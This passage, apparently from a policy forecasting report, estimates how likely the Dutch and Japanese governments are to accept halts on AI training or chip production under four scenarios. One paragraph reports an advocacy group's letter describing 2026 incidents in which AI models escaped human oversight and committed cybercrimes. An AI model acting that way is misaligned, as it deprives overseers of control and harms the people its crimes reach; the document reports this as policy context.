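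The sceptic is mostly right that the 2023 agreement does little to help predict whether either government would accept a large loss, though it does help predict which terms would make acceptance easier. The forecasts below therefore depend more on who proposes the halt than on both governments' agreement in 2023.

### Forecasts for four kinds of halt

"Acceptance" here means that a government signs a binding agreement or adopts binding rules within a year of a formal proposal. The main figure in each cell is for a temporary halt on training alone, and the figure in brackets is for a halt that also caps AI chip production. All the figures are judgements.

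| Case | Netherlands | Japan | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China agree on a halt | 90% (75%) | 85% (75%) | Moderate |
| The United States leads a halt without China | 55% (30%) | 50% (30%) | Low |
| Other countries urge a halt without the United States | 20% (5%) | 5% (2%) | Moderate |
| Governments propose a halt after a serious AI accident, and Washington does not oppose it | 80% (60%) | 75% (55%) | Low |

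A halt agreed between the US and China is the easiest kind for the Dutch and Japanese governments to accept. Washington would want their support, Beijing would have no reason to punish them for giving it, and ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose most of the affected orders anyway. The Dutch figure should fall to around 50% if the agreement gave Beijing a veto over ASML's sales to South Korea or Taiwan and the Dutch cabinet objected publicly. Japan's should fall by a similar amount if Washington negotiated without consulting Tokyo, or made concessions over Taiwan to get a deal.

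If China did not join a US-led halt, the Dutch and Japanese governments would still face strong American pressure to accept it, and they might find the evidence behind Washington's change of mind persuasive. But China could retaliate, keep training its own models and perhaps take the lead. If Congress passes the MATCH Act and the Dutch government adopts matching controls well before the deadline, the Dutch figure should rise to about 70%, because that would show the government will accept a large loss under American pressure. If it turns to the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument instead, 35% would be more reasonable. For Japan, the most useful sign would be METI drafting costly new controls on China before an American deadline forced it to, which would justify raising the Japanese figure to about 65%.

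A halt without the United States could grow out of the UN process or British diplomacy. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc. The Netherlands would probably sign a statement in support, as it did in September, but a binding halt would set it against Washington and would probably achieve little while American companies kept training. The Dutch figure should double if a Dutch minister proposes a specific threshold at which training must stop. Japan has been more reluctant to move ahead of Washington. Its figure should rise to perhaps 15% if it endorses the September call while the United States remains outside.

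An accident counts as "serious" here if investigators blame an advanced AI system for hundreds of deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage. Smaller incidents have not been enough. In a letter to the US Senate, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations described a wave of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. They asked for binding safety standards and independent audits. The September call, which cited similar behaviour, was for testing and international oversight.

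A disaster would raise V quickly and make the loss easier for ministers to defend, but the government's response would depend on the cause. If AI caused a power grid to fail, a government might ban AI from power grids and leave training unrestricted. If Washington opposed a halt even after the disaster, the figures for a training-only halt should fall to about 40% for the Netherlands and 15% for Japan.

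Both governments could reveal more about their likely response before any such disaster. The Dutch figure should rise if the cabinet asks the European Commission to withdraw the model responsible for the next significant incident. The best sign for Japan will be its revised AI law. If the law lets ministers order a company to stop a training run, Japan could do so within days of an accident, and its figure should rise to about 85%.
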